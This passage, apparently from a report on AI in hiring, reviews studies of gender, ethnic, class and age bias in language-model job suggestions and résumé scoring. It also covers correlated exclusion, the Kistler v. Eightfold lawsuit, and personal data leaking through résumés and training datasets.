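The last of these would also allow a check on individual lists. Suppose experts find 20 occupations equally suitable for a nurse, and women hold most of the jobs in 12 of them. Ten suggestions drawn at random from the 20 would include six female-dominated occupations on average. If the software consistently includes nine such occupations in its ten, similarity of work can't explain the difference.

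A counterfactual test needs no baseline, because the same skills should produce the same list of suggestions whatever the person's sex. It can't detect segregation that comes from the skills themselves, but it suits chatbots, whose input often includes a name or a pronoun.

### Suggestions from language models

In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) asked five Llama models to suggest jobs for a friend who had just lost theirs. They sent 300,000 prompts in English, Spanish and German, varying the friend's pronouns and country of origin. Their baseline was an even distribution of jobs across groups, which is easier to defend here than for a real recommender because the prompts contained no skills that could justify a difference.

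The five models differed greatly. Latxa often suggested jobs such as project manager for Canadian men, and caregiver or cleaner for Canadian women. The models further trained to follow instructions gave the most even suggestions, and Llama 3 Instruct was the most even. Some models that looked fairly balanced by sex or by country alone still gave skewed suggestions for particular combinations, such as women from Morocco. All five models are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

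Differences between two lists can also be noise. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five models for ten suitable job titles for each version. With GPT-4o-mini acting as an ordinary recruiter, the top five titles for the two versions had an average overlap of 0.37, on a scale where 1 means identical lists, equivalent to sharing fewer than three of the five titles. This low overlap is weak evidence of strong steering, because in a small repeat test on eight résumés, two answers to the same prompt overlapped about as little as answers for different sexes did. The remaining difference was a small tilt towards managerial jobs for men. Any study that compares single answers without such a repeat test will probably overstate bias.

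The instructions given to a model also affect which occupations it assigns to men and women. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a language model wrote essays about people's future careers. Under a neutral prompt, it gave male-stereotyped occupations to 67.5% of both men and women. Under a deliberately biased prompt, it gave female-stereotyped occupations to 93.5% of the women and male-stereotyped occupations to none of them. The neutral result would pass a test of equal treatment, but it suggests that the model defaulted to male-stereotyped occupations for everyone.

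A chatbot may advise a man and a woman to seek different things from the same job. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models for advice on negotiating a job offer. In the larger of their two experiments, with 80,000 queries, only first names and pronouns indicated the candidate's sex. All four models recommended lower salary targets for women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594.

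The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate. They gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women (odds ratios of 2.32 and 2.26, where 1 means no difference), and to share options and relocation help for men (0.61 and 0.63), although the candidates had expressed no preferences. These priorities closely matched the results of a separate survey in which 500 US adults rated each term as typical of a breadwinner or a caregiver. The study doesn't show whether people follow the advice. If they do, the advice could widen gaps between men and women in the same occupation, which a measure like gender segregation risk would miss.

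Some of the clearest differences are between social classes. For *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six models to act as a school counsellor and collected 243,000 answers about fictional students. When the prompt contained little except a label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than an unlabelled student's on a four-point scale, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher. They also steered affluent students towards advanced courses more often. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in university recommendations. The universities that the model Mistral recommended for "low-class" profiles had an average reputation score 41% lower than those it recommended for "high-class" profiles.

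Some differences favoured disadvantaged groups. Adamczyk and colleagues found, for instance, that the models rated African American girls above the unlabelled student in college counselling. Better information also removed much of the bias. When the description included average grades and attendance, the typical difference linked to class labels fell from 0.31 points to 0.08.

This suggests that errors in skill extraction and bias in suggestions can compound each other. If the software misses half of someone's skills, a language model has less evidence to use and may rely more on their name, address or school. This is an inference, because Adamczyk and colleagues varied school records, not skill profiles. It would be easy to test by deleting skills from profiles and repeating the counterfactual comparison.

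### What happens when suggestions repeat

People can only click on the jobs a recommender shows them, and those clicks often help to train its next version.

Such a loop does not always make things worse. Imagine that 70% of the jobs a woman sees are in female-dominated occupations and that she is equally likely to click on any of them. About 70% of her clicks will then be on such jobs. If the next version shows jobs in proportion to clicks, the share stays at 70%. But many rankings favour whatever is already popular. If the next version weights each type of job by the square of its share of clicks, the new share is:

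*p*′ = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

The share then rises from 70% to 84% after one round and 97% after two, even though the woman's preferences never change. The updating rule matters more here than the initial skew.

Simulations in another field also suggest that the choice of algorithm matters. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) models recommendations of places to visit in Boston. With repeated retraining, the algorithms differed more in how much they segregated residents by income.

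The closest work on the labour market is a simulation in *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2022). It models help from an employment service rather than job suggestions, but it contains a similar loop. Each simulated person has two skills and belongs to one of two groups. Both groups have the same average on the first skill, but the "privileged" group has a higher average on the second. Employers see both skills, while the service sees only the first and uses it to predict how quickly each person will find work.

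People with good predicted prospects get brief help and return to the job market immediately. Those with poor predicted prospects get longer help, which keeps them off the market for five time steps. Everyone who finds a job is added to the data the service uses for its next predictions, so the data increasingly reflect the service's earlier decisions.

Scher and colleagues ran the simulation with and without group membership as an input to the predictions. Without it, the skill gap between the groups barely changed in most scenarios. Including it narrowed the gap in every scenario, probably because more people from the disadvantaged group got the longer help, but never closed it. It also led the service to misjudge some people because of their group. Of the people labelled as having poor prospects, 10% to 20% actually had good ones and would have been labelled correctly if they had belonged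 to the other group. When employers were biased as well, that share roughly doubled.

The simulation uses invented data and assumes that there are enough jobs for everyone with enough skill, so its numbers don't apply to a real employment service. It still shows that a service monitoring a recommender could mistake a narrowing gap between groups for progress if it tracks only current jobseekers. When employers were biased and only people with good predicted prospects received help, the gap narrowed even without group membership as an input. This happened largely because the most skilled members of the privileged group found work quickly and left the pool, which lowered the average skill of those who remained.

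## Ranking applicants: how résumé cues to sex, ethnicity and age affect scores

Software that ranks applicants gives each application a match score, or sometimes just a yes or no. Some vendors train a model on past applications, so that it learns which combinations of skills, job titles and experience led to an interview or an offer. Others give a general language model the job advertisement and the résumé, and ask it to score the candidate or pick the better of two. In some systems, one model first summarises the résumé, and a recruiter or a second model then assesses the summary.

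The employer then takes everyone above a cut-off, or the top few. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), a language model rated applicants out of 5, and the racial gap in pass rates depended on the pass mark applied to those ratings. White applicants passed more often when the pass mark was 4 and less often when it was 5. With a pass mark of 3, there was almost no difference.

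Small differences also matter when scores bunch together. If 60 of 200 applicants score between 80 and 82 out of 100, and the employer interviews the top 20, a single point can determine who gets an interview.

### What remains after the name is gone

Employers increasingly remove names and contact details before scoring, but the rest of a résumé still contains proxies for sex and ethnicity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues measured how much these reveal. They had a language model write a nameless résumé for each of 100 job advertisements from Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each résumé with the same qualifications but different languages, student activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One version might list Mandarin and chess, and another Malay and volunteering at a mosque.

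Language models almost perfectly identified the group each résumé was meant to suggest. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the listed languages alone, with an F1 score of about 0.97. Languages did not help it identify sex, for which the score was 0.47 with or without them. Adding activities raised that score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. Human volunteers who saw all the details did about as well as the model.

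Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so their test doesn't show whether the other details would reveal ethnicity by themselves. *Beyond the Name* (2026) identifies this gap in earlier work and addresses it with 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all of which list English as their only language. German résumés can also reveal sex through job titles, which often have a male and a female form, such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau*. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) replaces these words with neutral forms before testing whether the remaining vocabulary reveals sex or ethnicity.

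Schools and graduation years are also proxies. For example, an applicant who attended a women's college is almost certainly a woman. Reducing a résumé to a skill profile would probably remove some of these cues, such as a mention of a mosque, but it would keep others, such as languages, because they are skills.

### How much the cues change the outcome

Tan and colleagues gave 18 models two tests. In the first, the model chose between the plain résumé and a version with personal details, or declared a tie. In the second, it scored all 41 résumés for a job from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group had a résumé with the top score. The gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points in both tests. Chinese men most often came first, and Chinese and Caucasian résumés generally ranked above Indian and Malay ones. In the scoring test, men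 also ranked above women in all four ethnic groups.

Relevance could explain part of this, since a model might reasonably treat a robotics club as evidence of technical interest. But the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested when the résumés differed only in the stated language and no job explicitly required one. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, so the gaps show how models respond to strong cues and don't estimate discrimination in real hiring.

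Asking a model for a short rationale before its verdict doesn't reliably make it fairer. The average gap rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the paired choices and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring. But some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant direction overall, so the results don't show that rationales cause bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) also found no consistent benefit in older models. Asking for reasons did make the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

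A résumé's wording can matter as much as the name on it. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of their matched résumés, for men and women from six ethnic groups. Besides names and pronouns, the male and female versions differed in phrases such as "technical lead" and "people manager". When asked to consider the whole profile, all five models estimated higher salaries for the men, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average.

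To separate the effects of name and wording, the researchers swapped them in 300 résumés and tested four models. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but raised it in only one when they acted as a senior expert trained in fairness. Masculine wording raised the estimate in every case. An extractor could well map "technical lead" and "people manager" to different skills, so removing the name would leave the part of the gap due to wording.

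Differences between ethnic groups varied by model. They are hard to interpret because the models classified only 8% of the White versions as White.

Keita and colleagues used small or older models, and a salary estimate isn't a hiring decision, but their experiment shows why a test that changes only names can miss part of the problem.

### When a summary replaces the résumé

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested systems that summarise résumés first. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names that suggested different combinations of sex and race. In each summary, three sentences reported facts from the résumé, and a fourth explained how the applicant's experience fitted the job.

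Changing the applicant's name hardly changed the facts. It usually changed the fourth sentence only a little, but occasionally a lot. In one application for a chief executive's job, Llama's output included an "ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but listed staff management and financial accountability as things the applicant had done under a Black man's name.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score applicants from 1 to 10, with 6 as one of the pass marks. They compared the decisions for every pair of names. Eight names make 28 pairs, so if seven versions pass and one fails, the decision differs in 7 of the 28, or 25%. On average, it differed in this share of pairs:

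| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The whole résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| All four sentences | 4.4% | 4.4% |

These figures are for summaries by Gemma, whose fourth sentences varied most with the name. Full summaries were not clearly worse than the résumés, but the evaluative fourth sentence was clearly worse when used alone.

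When the scoring models read only that sentence, no group consistently scored lower. An audit that compares group averages would therefore find almost no difference, even though some individuals passed under one name and failed under another. Much of this instability had little to do with names. Of the cases where changing the name had a large effect on the sentence, 72% to 88% were also unstable when the researchers reran the model with the same name, so running each résumé twice would flag most of these cases for a human to check.

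In an earlier experiment, summaries did widen a gap between groups. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) used Llama 2 to summarise résumés and Llama 3 to choose whom to interview. The gap between the groups of names with the highest and lowest interview rates was 5.2 percentage points when Llama 2 was given the names, and 2 points when only Llama 3 was given them.

### Schools and age

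In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score 400 pairs of résumés and job descriptions from 1 to 10. They tested each pair with 80 combinations of names and colleges. In the first Llama model, sex affected scores in about 60% of the 40 occupational groups and race in about 80%. The GPT models and the later Llama models showed little sign of either effect.

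The college on a résumé affected Llama 3.1's scores in 40% of the occupational groups, up from 20% in the previous version. These percentages count every detectable effect, however small. On average, replacing an Ivy League university with a women's college or a historically Black college changed Llama 3.1's score by at most 0.034 points. A difference of that size would matter only between applicants who are almost tied, though the effect could be larger in individual occupations.

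Age has a larger and more consistent effect. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open-weight models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The candidates were structured profiles with job titles, degree subjects and skills, so this experiment is the closest of the group to ranking by skill profile. They changed one candidate's name and graduation date. All ten models chose candidates over 45 less often than candidates under 35, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

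Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates during post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. However, changing only the graduation date makes older candidates seem to have taken longer to build the same record, so a model could be reacting to that as well as to age.

Asking models opinion questions would not have revealed this. In *BiasLab* (2026), the answers from all ten models tested disagreed with the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and the answers from nine favoured older workers overall.

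### Why studies disagree about sex and race

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models pairs of profiles that differed only in name and asked whether to call each candidate back. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. For comparison, the paper cites a field experiment at 108 large US companies in which human recruiters favoured White-sounding names by 1.6 points.

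None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The apparent reversal over time depends on a single 2023 model, but the pattern among newer models appears in most of those tested.

Other studies found different patterns:

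| Study | Cues | What the model decided | Sex | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | US names | Call back or not | Men ahead in the 2023 model; later, women ahead or no gap | White names ahead in the 2023 model; later, Black names ahead or no gap |
| Bone and colleagues | US names | Better of two candidates | Women mostly ahead | Black names mostly ahead |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Names or pronouns | Hiring and pay | Women hired more often, but mostly offered less | Not tested |
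| Keita and colleagues | Names, pronouns, affiliations and wording | Salary | Men ahead | Varied by model |
| Iso and colleagues | Names and colleges | Score from 1 to 10 | Little difference in most newer models | Little difference in most newer models |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities and hobbies | Score, or choice between two résumés | Men ahead in scoring; mixed in paired choices | Chinese and Caucasian ahead of Indian and Malay |

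Some of these results are compatible. Gerszberg and colleagues tested the same models on the same résumés and found that women were 14% more likely to be hired, but most models suggested lower pay for them. A company using one model could therefore favor women in its shortlists and men in its salary offers.

Bias can differ even between models in the same family. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black-sounding names in Llama 3.1 8B, but almost none in the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

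The effects of country and type of cue are harder to separate, because Tan and colleagues studied different ethnic groups from those in the US experiments and used no names. Developers may have trained their models not to penalise familiar American names without doing the same for mentions of Tamil or Malay. This is a guess, since none of these studies tested the same models with both designs.

Scoring and choosing can also give different results. A coarse scale can hide a slight preference because two candidates may both get an 8, but a model forced to choose between them must break the tie. Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) found in *FAIRE* that GPT-4o-mini's average scores moved by no more than 0.03 points when they changed the racial cues. When the model ranked five résumés from 1 (best) to 5, the average position was below 2 for Black candidates and 4.3 for Native American candidates.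 The ranking test used different original résumés for each group, so their quality may explain some of that gap.

Finally, some experiments can detect smaller effects than others. Iso and colleagues found no clear racial bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Gao and colleagues did. In Gao and colleagues' larger study, the model made different decisions for the two names in only 6% of 24,024 pairs. Iso and colleagues used scores from 1 to 10 and a statistical method that sets weak effects to zero, so they could easily have missed such a small gap.

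### Rejected everywhere

When many employers use the same or similar models, they may all reject the same applicant. Researchers call this correlated or systemic exclusion. Using different models may not prevent it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models from the same company tend to make similar mistakes, including when judging how well a résumé fits a job.

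Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of their ten models chose that person in fewer than half of the trials. By this measure, 5.6% of candidates were excluded with the raw models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. If the models made independent decisions and each candidate had an even chance, about 1% of candidates would be excluded (11 of the 1,024 possible combinations of decisions). If the models always agreed, 50% would be excluded.

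Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, which is partly what employers want. But for the same underlying profiles, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of age, sex and race. It averaged 20.1% for the older candidates and 14.5% for the younger ones.

These percentages don't carry over directly to real job searches, because all ten models compared each candidate with the same single rival, whereas real applicants compete with different people at each employer.

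The best evidence from real applications comes from pymetrics, which scores people on online games rather than résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the software. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions were independent, only about 0.02% of these applicants would have been rejected all ten times. This rough calculation ignores differences between positions, but the researchers' own analysis also found that more applicants were rejected from every position they applied for than would be expected by chance.

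They then ran every applicant through every pymetrics model and found that at least one model would have recommended each person. Some people were therefore shut out partly because of where they applied. The system also reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. A platform that shares one skill profile between employers could spread an extraction error in the same way.

Employers often buy screening software from the same few suppliers, including Workday, which faces a US class action alleging that its software discriminates. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes how companies that used the same algorithm repeatedly rejected Kyle Behm, apparently because it detected signs of his mental health condition.

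The paper examines who ultimately gets jobs under such a system, rather than how many rejections each person receives. Employers that all rank the same person first can't all hire that person, so most must move further down their lists. This helps candidates in the middle of a shared ranking, but not those below every employer's cut-off.

### Eightfold's comparison

Some vendors argue that a model built for hiring can be both fairer and more accurate than a general language model. Eightfold, which sells recruitment software, made this case by comparing its own Match Score with nine general models in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025). All four authors worked for the company.

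The researchers used about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024. Eightfold's software removed names and other personal details, extracted a list of skills and passed the same masked résumé to every model. The researchers measured accuracy by how well the scores predicted success, such as an interview or an offer. They measured fairness by the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. US guidelines treat values below 0.8 as a warning sign.

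| Model | Accuracy (AUC) | Lowest ratio by sex | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by sex and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score was the most accurate and had the most even results by race, although GPT-4o's results were more even by sex. The general models are now old, and they received only a prompt, while Eightfold had trained Match Score on hiring data. If recruiters saw Match Score when they made the original decisions, its accuracy would partly reflect its influence on them.

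The fairness figures also depend on the cut-off. For each model, candidates counted as selected if they scored at or above that model's median score. For Match Score, this included roughly 60% to 70% of candidates in most groups. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could see quite different ratios.

The lowest ratio can also mislead readers about who is affected. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, 0.774, compares Native American applicants with Asian applicants, whom it selected most often. Its selection rates for Black and White applicants were much closer, at 65.9% and 68.5%.

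Unlike the experiments with matched résumés, this comparison used real people with different qualifications who applied for different jobs. The racial gaps in the general models could therefore come from proxies that remained after masking, differences in experience, or both. Testing altered copies of the same masked résumés would help separate these explanations.

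## Personal data: what is collected, inferred and leaked

To score people, screening software needs information about them, and it often holds more than they sent. If the shop worker applies for a supervisor's job, the system could hold several kinds of data:

| Kind of data | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Résumé, contact details, answers to screening questions | The worker |
| Observed | Type of device, pages visited | The application website |
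| Added | An old online profile, an earlier application | Public websites, the employer's records |
| Inferred | "Uses stock-control software", a predicted next job | The software |
| Results | A match score, a rejection | The software and the employer |

The worker knows about the first row but may not know about the others.

Chatbots can collect more personal data than forms because people explain themselves in conversation. A worker who is asked why they left a warehouse job might mention a back injury. The system needs only the skills from that job, but the transcript also includes the mention of the injury.

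The employer receives the profile, but the software supplier usually stores it and may send the text to another company's language model. Some suppliers use the same data for several employers, as pymetrics did with people's game results. If the supplier trains its next model on past applications, deleting a résumé later won't remove what the model learned from it.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited several suppliers of AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. It found that some tools collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. Suppliers used it to build large databases of potential candidates without those people's knowledge.

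### What a list of skills can reveal

European data protection law gives extra protection to information about health, religion, ethnic origin and trade union membership, among other things. A skill profile may have no field for any of these, but the skills it lists can reveal them. "Leading Friday prayers" suggests that someone is Muslim, and "using a screen reader" suggests a visual impairment. Someone who has "represented colleagues at disciplinary hearings" may well be active in a union.

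Even a strong clue of this kind can lead to wrong inferences about most of the people it applies to. Suppose that 1% of applicants are deaf, and that 60% of deaf applicants and 1% of hearing applicants list sign language as a skill. Among 10,000 applicants, 60 deaf people and 99 hearing people would list it. An applicant who lists it therefore has a 60/159, or about 38%, chance of being deaf, compared with 1% for all applicants. A system that inferred deafness from this skill would expose the disability of the 60 deaf applicants and wrongly label the 99 hearing applicants as deaf.

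Entries that are harmless on their own can also reveal private information when combined. A nurse's profile might show a year without work, then a part-time desk job, and no recent experience of lifting patients. None of the entries mentions health, but a reader could easily guess that the nurse had been injured.

The evidence is most direct for ethnicity, because in Tan and colleagues' experiment a language model inferred ethnicity from the languages listed. The evidence for risks involving health, disability and union activity relies more on examples like the ones above.

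Mapping skills to a taxonomy removes some of these clues, but a system that records provenance also keeps the original passage, such as "treasurer of the local mosque". The system could show the passage to the applicant and to auditors, and only the mapped skill to recruiters.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

A US lawsuit describes in unusual detail what one system allegedly does with personal data. On January 20, 2026, two California jobseekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, the recruitment software company whose Match Score did well in the company's own comparison with general language models. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), they ask to represent every US resident whom Eightfold's tools evaluated for a US job within the time limit for claims.

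Kistler has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through links to an Eightfold web address. Bhaumik, who has more than ten years of experience in project management, applied to Microsoft for a job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. Both say they never got an interview for any job they applied for through Eightfold. Neither could see her score, so the complaint can't show that a low score caused the rejections.

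The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold combines an applicant's résumé with the employer's records, data on comparable employees elsewhere, and information from sites such as LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow. They base much of this on Eightfold's marketing, patent and privacy policy. The policy, as they quote it, also covers inferences about people's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". They allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate them for later jobs or to evaluate other people.

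Their most serious claim is that Eightfold also gathered their social media profiles, location data, device activity and cookies. They make it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning they think it is true but don't have direct knowledge.

**The match score.** The score runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. The plaintiffs take their account of it largely from a blog post by an Eightfold engineer, who described three steps:

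1. A language model turns the job and the applicant's profile into embeddings. The software can then recognise that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer may have similar abilities.
2. The software calculates more specific measures. One is the overlap between the applicant's skills and those the job requires. Others cover the applicant's past and predicted job titles, the similarity between past employers and the hiring company, and the likelihood that the applicant would join such a company. The software also compares the applicant with the hiring manager and with high performers who have done the job.
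3. A model combines these measures into one prediction of success. It learned how to do this from tens of millions of past pairs of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

Much of the second step isn't about skills. An applicant could show that a listed skill is wrong, but would find it much harder to dispute a predicted future job title. Eightfold describes the result as the match between a candidate and a particular job, not a general grade for the person. The plaintiffs allege that employers typically review only highly ranked candidates.

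**The "consumer report" theory.** The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports that employers use in hiring, as well as the credit reports it is best known for regulating. It defines a consumer reporting agency as a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply reports to others. Information from such an agency is a consumer report if it concerns matters such as a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, and someone uses it or expects to use it to decide on credit, insurance or employment.

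The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold fits the first definition because it evaluates applicants for paying employers, and that its scored profiles fit the second. As the National Law Review points out, the plaintiffs need to show that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that the software is biased.

If the court agreed, applicants would gain several rights:

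| When | What the Act would require | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| Before the employer gets a report | The employer tells the applicant in a separate document and gets permission. It certifies to Eightfold that it has done so. | They received no such document, and Eightfold obtained no certification. |
| While preparing a report | Eightfold follows reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible. | Eightfold's information is often inaccurate. |
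| When an applicant asks | Eightfold discloses the information it holds and where it came from. | Applicants can't see the data from third parties. |
| Before the employer rejects someone because of a report | The employer provides a copy and explains the applicant's rights. | They received neither. |
| When an applicant disputes an entry | Eightfold investigates and corrects any error. | Applicants have no way to correct errors. |

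These duties would give the shop worker a chance to find the invented stock-control skill and the missing "train employees" before the employer made a final decision. The Act covers incomplete as well as inaccurate information, so it would apply to both errors.

The Act sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. One violation for each of a million applicants would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, before any punitive damages. The plaintiffs also sued under a similar California law, which sets damages of at least $10,000.

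Eightfold denies the allegations. According to LegalReader, Eightfold spokesperson Kurt Foeller told Reuters that the platform uses data that candidates have shared or customers have provided.

The case moved from state to federal court, and in April 2026 Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. The company argued that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information people provide for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In a further brief, Eightfold said that it doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's July summary, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

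Jon Polenberg argues in a TechTarget opinion article, *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), that what matters legally is who operates the reporting function, not who builds the tool. He compares Eightfold's platform to database software, whose maker doesn't become a reporting agency just because customers store personal data in it.

The comparison is strong if Eightfold only processes each employer's own data, and weaker if it adds information about an applicant from elsewhere. Its statements about third-party sources also allow for an intermediate case that is harder to judge. A company could train its model on public profiles and other employers' data, then score each applicant using only what that applicant submitted. It would not compile a dossier on the applicant, but outside data would still affect the score.

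The plaintiffs in this harder case cite a circular on hiring scores that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, published in 2024 and later withdrew. The circular said that a company could count as assembling or evaluating consumer information if it collected data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, eight months before the lawsuit, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The underlying law hasn't changed, as Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) notes. The withdrawal covered 67 documents, and NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the notice did not question their content. The withdrawal may not be final, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

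The plaintiffs can therefore still use the circular's reasoning, but it carries less authority. The withdrawal may also weaken their claim that Eightfold broke the law wilfully, which rests partly on the company's knowledge of published guidance. All the job applications with specific dates in the complaint came after the withdrawal.

On October 1, 2026, Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the consumer-report question as undecided.

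### Résumés in a public training dataset

Personal data can also leak without hiring software. Some people post their résumés online, where programs that copy web pages for AI training can find them.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion web images and their captions. They estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés. They also found credit card and passport numbers.

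The dataset's creators had warned that it very likely contained sensitive data, and they supplied a tool that blurs faces but leaves the text of résumés readable. Hong and colleagues estimated that the tool missed at least 100 million real faces, and anyone who downloads the dataset can turn it off.

CommonPool is a list of links, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. Deleting a résumé from a personal website therefore stops later users from downloading it there, but doesn't remove the copies that others already have. People can ask to have their data removed from the list, but first they have to find out it is there. By the time of the study, users had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets 2.2 million times.

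It is unclear whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool, but it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an earlier dataset that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Other researchers have extracted personal information from ChatGPT, and near-copies of training images from image generators. Hong and colleagues stress that a résumé's presence in a dataset does not mean that a model will reveal it.

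### Collecting less and removing identifiers

The simplest way to protect personal data is not to collect it. A system that matches people on skills and work experience doesn't need a photograph or a date of birth. But collecting less leaves less evidence for inferring skills, which may hurt people with short or unusual résumés.

When a project does need real résumés, it can reduce the risk at several stages. *JobHop v2*, for example, began with about 440,000 résumés held by VDAB, the Flemish employment service. Before sharing them, VDAB pseudonymised them by replacing names and other directly identifying details with a placeholder. It also replaced rare terms, since an unusual word can also identify a person.

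The masked text could still contain personal information. A made-up résumé in the paper, meant to resemble the masked ones, shows a nationality, a year of birth and a postcode.

The researchers' agreement with VDAB therefore barred them from sending any résumé to an outside service, so they ran an openly available language model on a single workstation with two graphics processors. This kept about 400,000 résumés away from commercial AI providers, but it can't protect against a mistake or misuse by someone with access to the workstation.

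The published dataset contains 355,315 careers. The researchers removed locations, replaced exact dates with quarters of a year, coded jobs as ESCO occupations and grouped education into five levels. They had also told the model to extract only technical skills so that it wouldn't invent soft skills. This probably helped privacy too, because it left out entries such as "supporting people with depression".

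Masking can reduce the quality of a skill profile. If VDAB's software masks the name of a rare craft, no extractor can recover that skill. This would mainly affect people who do unusual work, whom extraction software may already serve badly.

Software that removes identifiers automatically also misses some. Jensen, Zhang and Plank (2021), in *De-identification of Privacy-related Entities in Job Postings*, trained models to find names, contact details, organisations, locations and professions in job advertisements. Their best model had a recall of about 87%, so it missed roughly one identifier in eight. If detections are independent, the chance of finding all the identifiers in a document that contains ten is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%.

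Newer models may do better, and Jensen and colleagues cite systems for medical records with F1 scores above 0.98. Their own test gives little evidence about personal names, because the dataset contained only 108. Résumés also differ from job advertisements, so anyone who relies on automatic removal should measure recall on their own documents.

### How a career can identify someone

A career can remain identifiable even if the software finds every name, because few people have held the same jobs at the same times.

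In an invented example, 900 people in a dataset have worked first as a cook and then as a bus driver. The start dates of each job are spread evenly and independently over ten years. If the dataset allows *n* possible pairs of start dates, the chance that none of the other 899 people has the same pair as a given person is:

P(unique) = (1 − 1/*n*)⁸⁹⁹

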